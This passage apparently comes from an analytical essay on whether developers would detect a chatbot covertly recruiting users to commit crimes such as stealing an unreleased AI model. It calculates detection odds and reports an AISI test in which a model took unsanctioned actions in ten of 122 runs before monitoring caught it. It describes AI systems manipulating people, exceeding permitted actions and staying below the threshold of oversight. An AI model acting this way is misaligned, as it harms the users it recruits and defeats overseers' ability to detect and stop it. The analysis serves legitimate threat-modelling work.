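If half of users recognised an approach, a tenth of those reported it, and the developer took a tenth of the reports seriously, *p* would be 1 in 200. If the approach was so gradual that only one user in 100 recognised it, *p* would fall to 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 approaches would have a 37 percent chance of all staying secret. The possibility of such gradual approaches is the supporters' best reply to the arithmetic, but it is a weaker reply once the chatbot has to ask for something that is plainly a crime.

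A developer might also treat each report as an isolated malfunction. This would usually be correct, because chatbots produce strange and harmful replies for many reasons. Google's response to the Gavalas lawsuit, that "AI models are not perfect", may be a fair description of what happened. Suppose a developer investigated only after three reports instead of after the first. With 100 approaches and a 1 in 100 chance of a report each time, the chance of escaping investigation would rise from 37 percent to 92 percent. With 10,000 approaches and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a report each time, it would rise from 1 in 22,000 to only about 1 in 360. Slowness to recognise a pattern would therefore matter much more for a small number of approaches than for a large campaign.

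One serious report can lead investigators to many other incidents if they have the records and read them. After AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during the July test, its staff searched the transcripts of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have far more text to search. It could use software for most of the searching, but it would need to know what to look for.

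Discovering the conversations after a helper has acted does not undo the act. In AISI's test, the model began its unsanctioned activity on 25 July, and monitoring detected it three days later. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but an employee needs only one evening to copy a file. By the time a developer traced the theft of an unreleased AI model to a conversation, the copy could be on a computer outside the developer's control. Discovery would be much more useful against a helper who had to keep spying for years, since investigators could stop him partway through.
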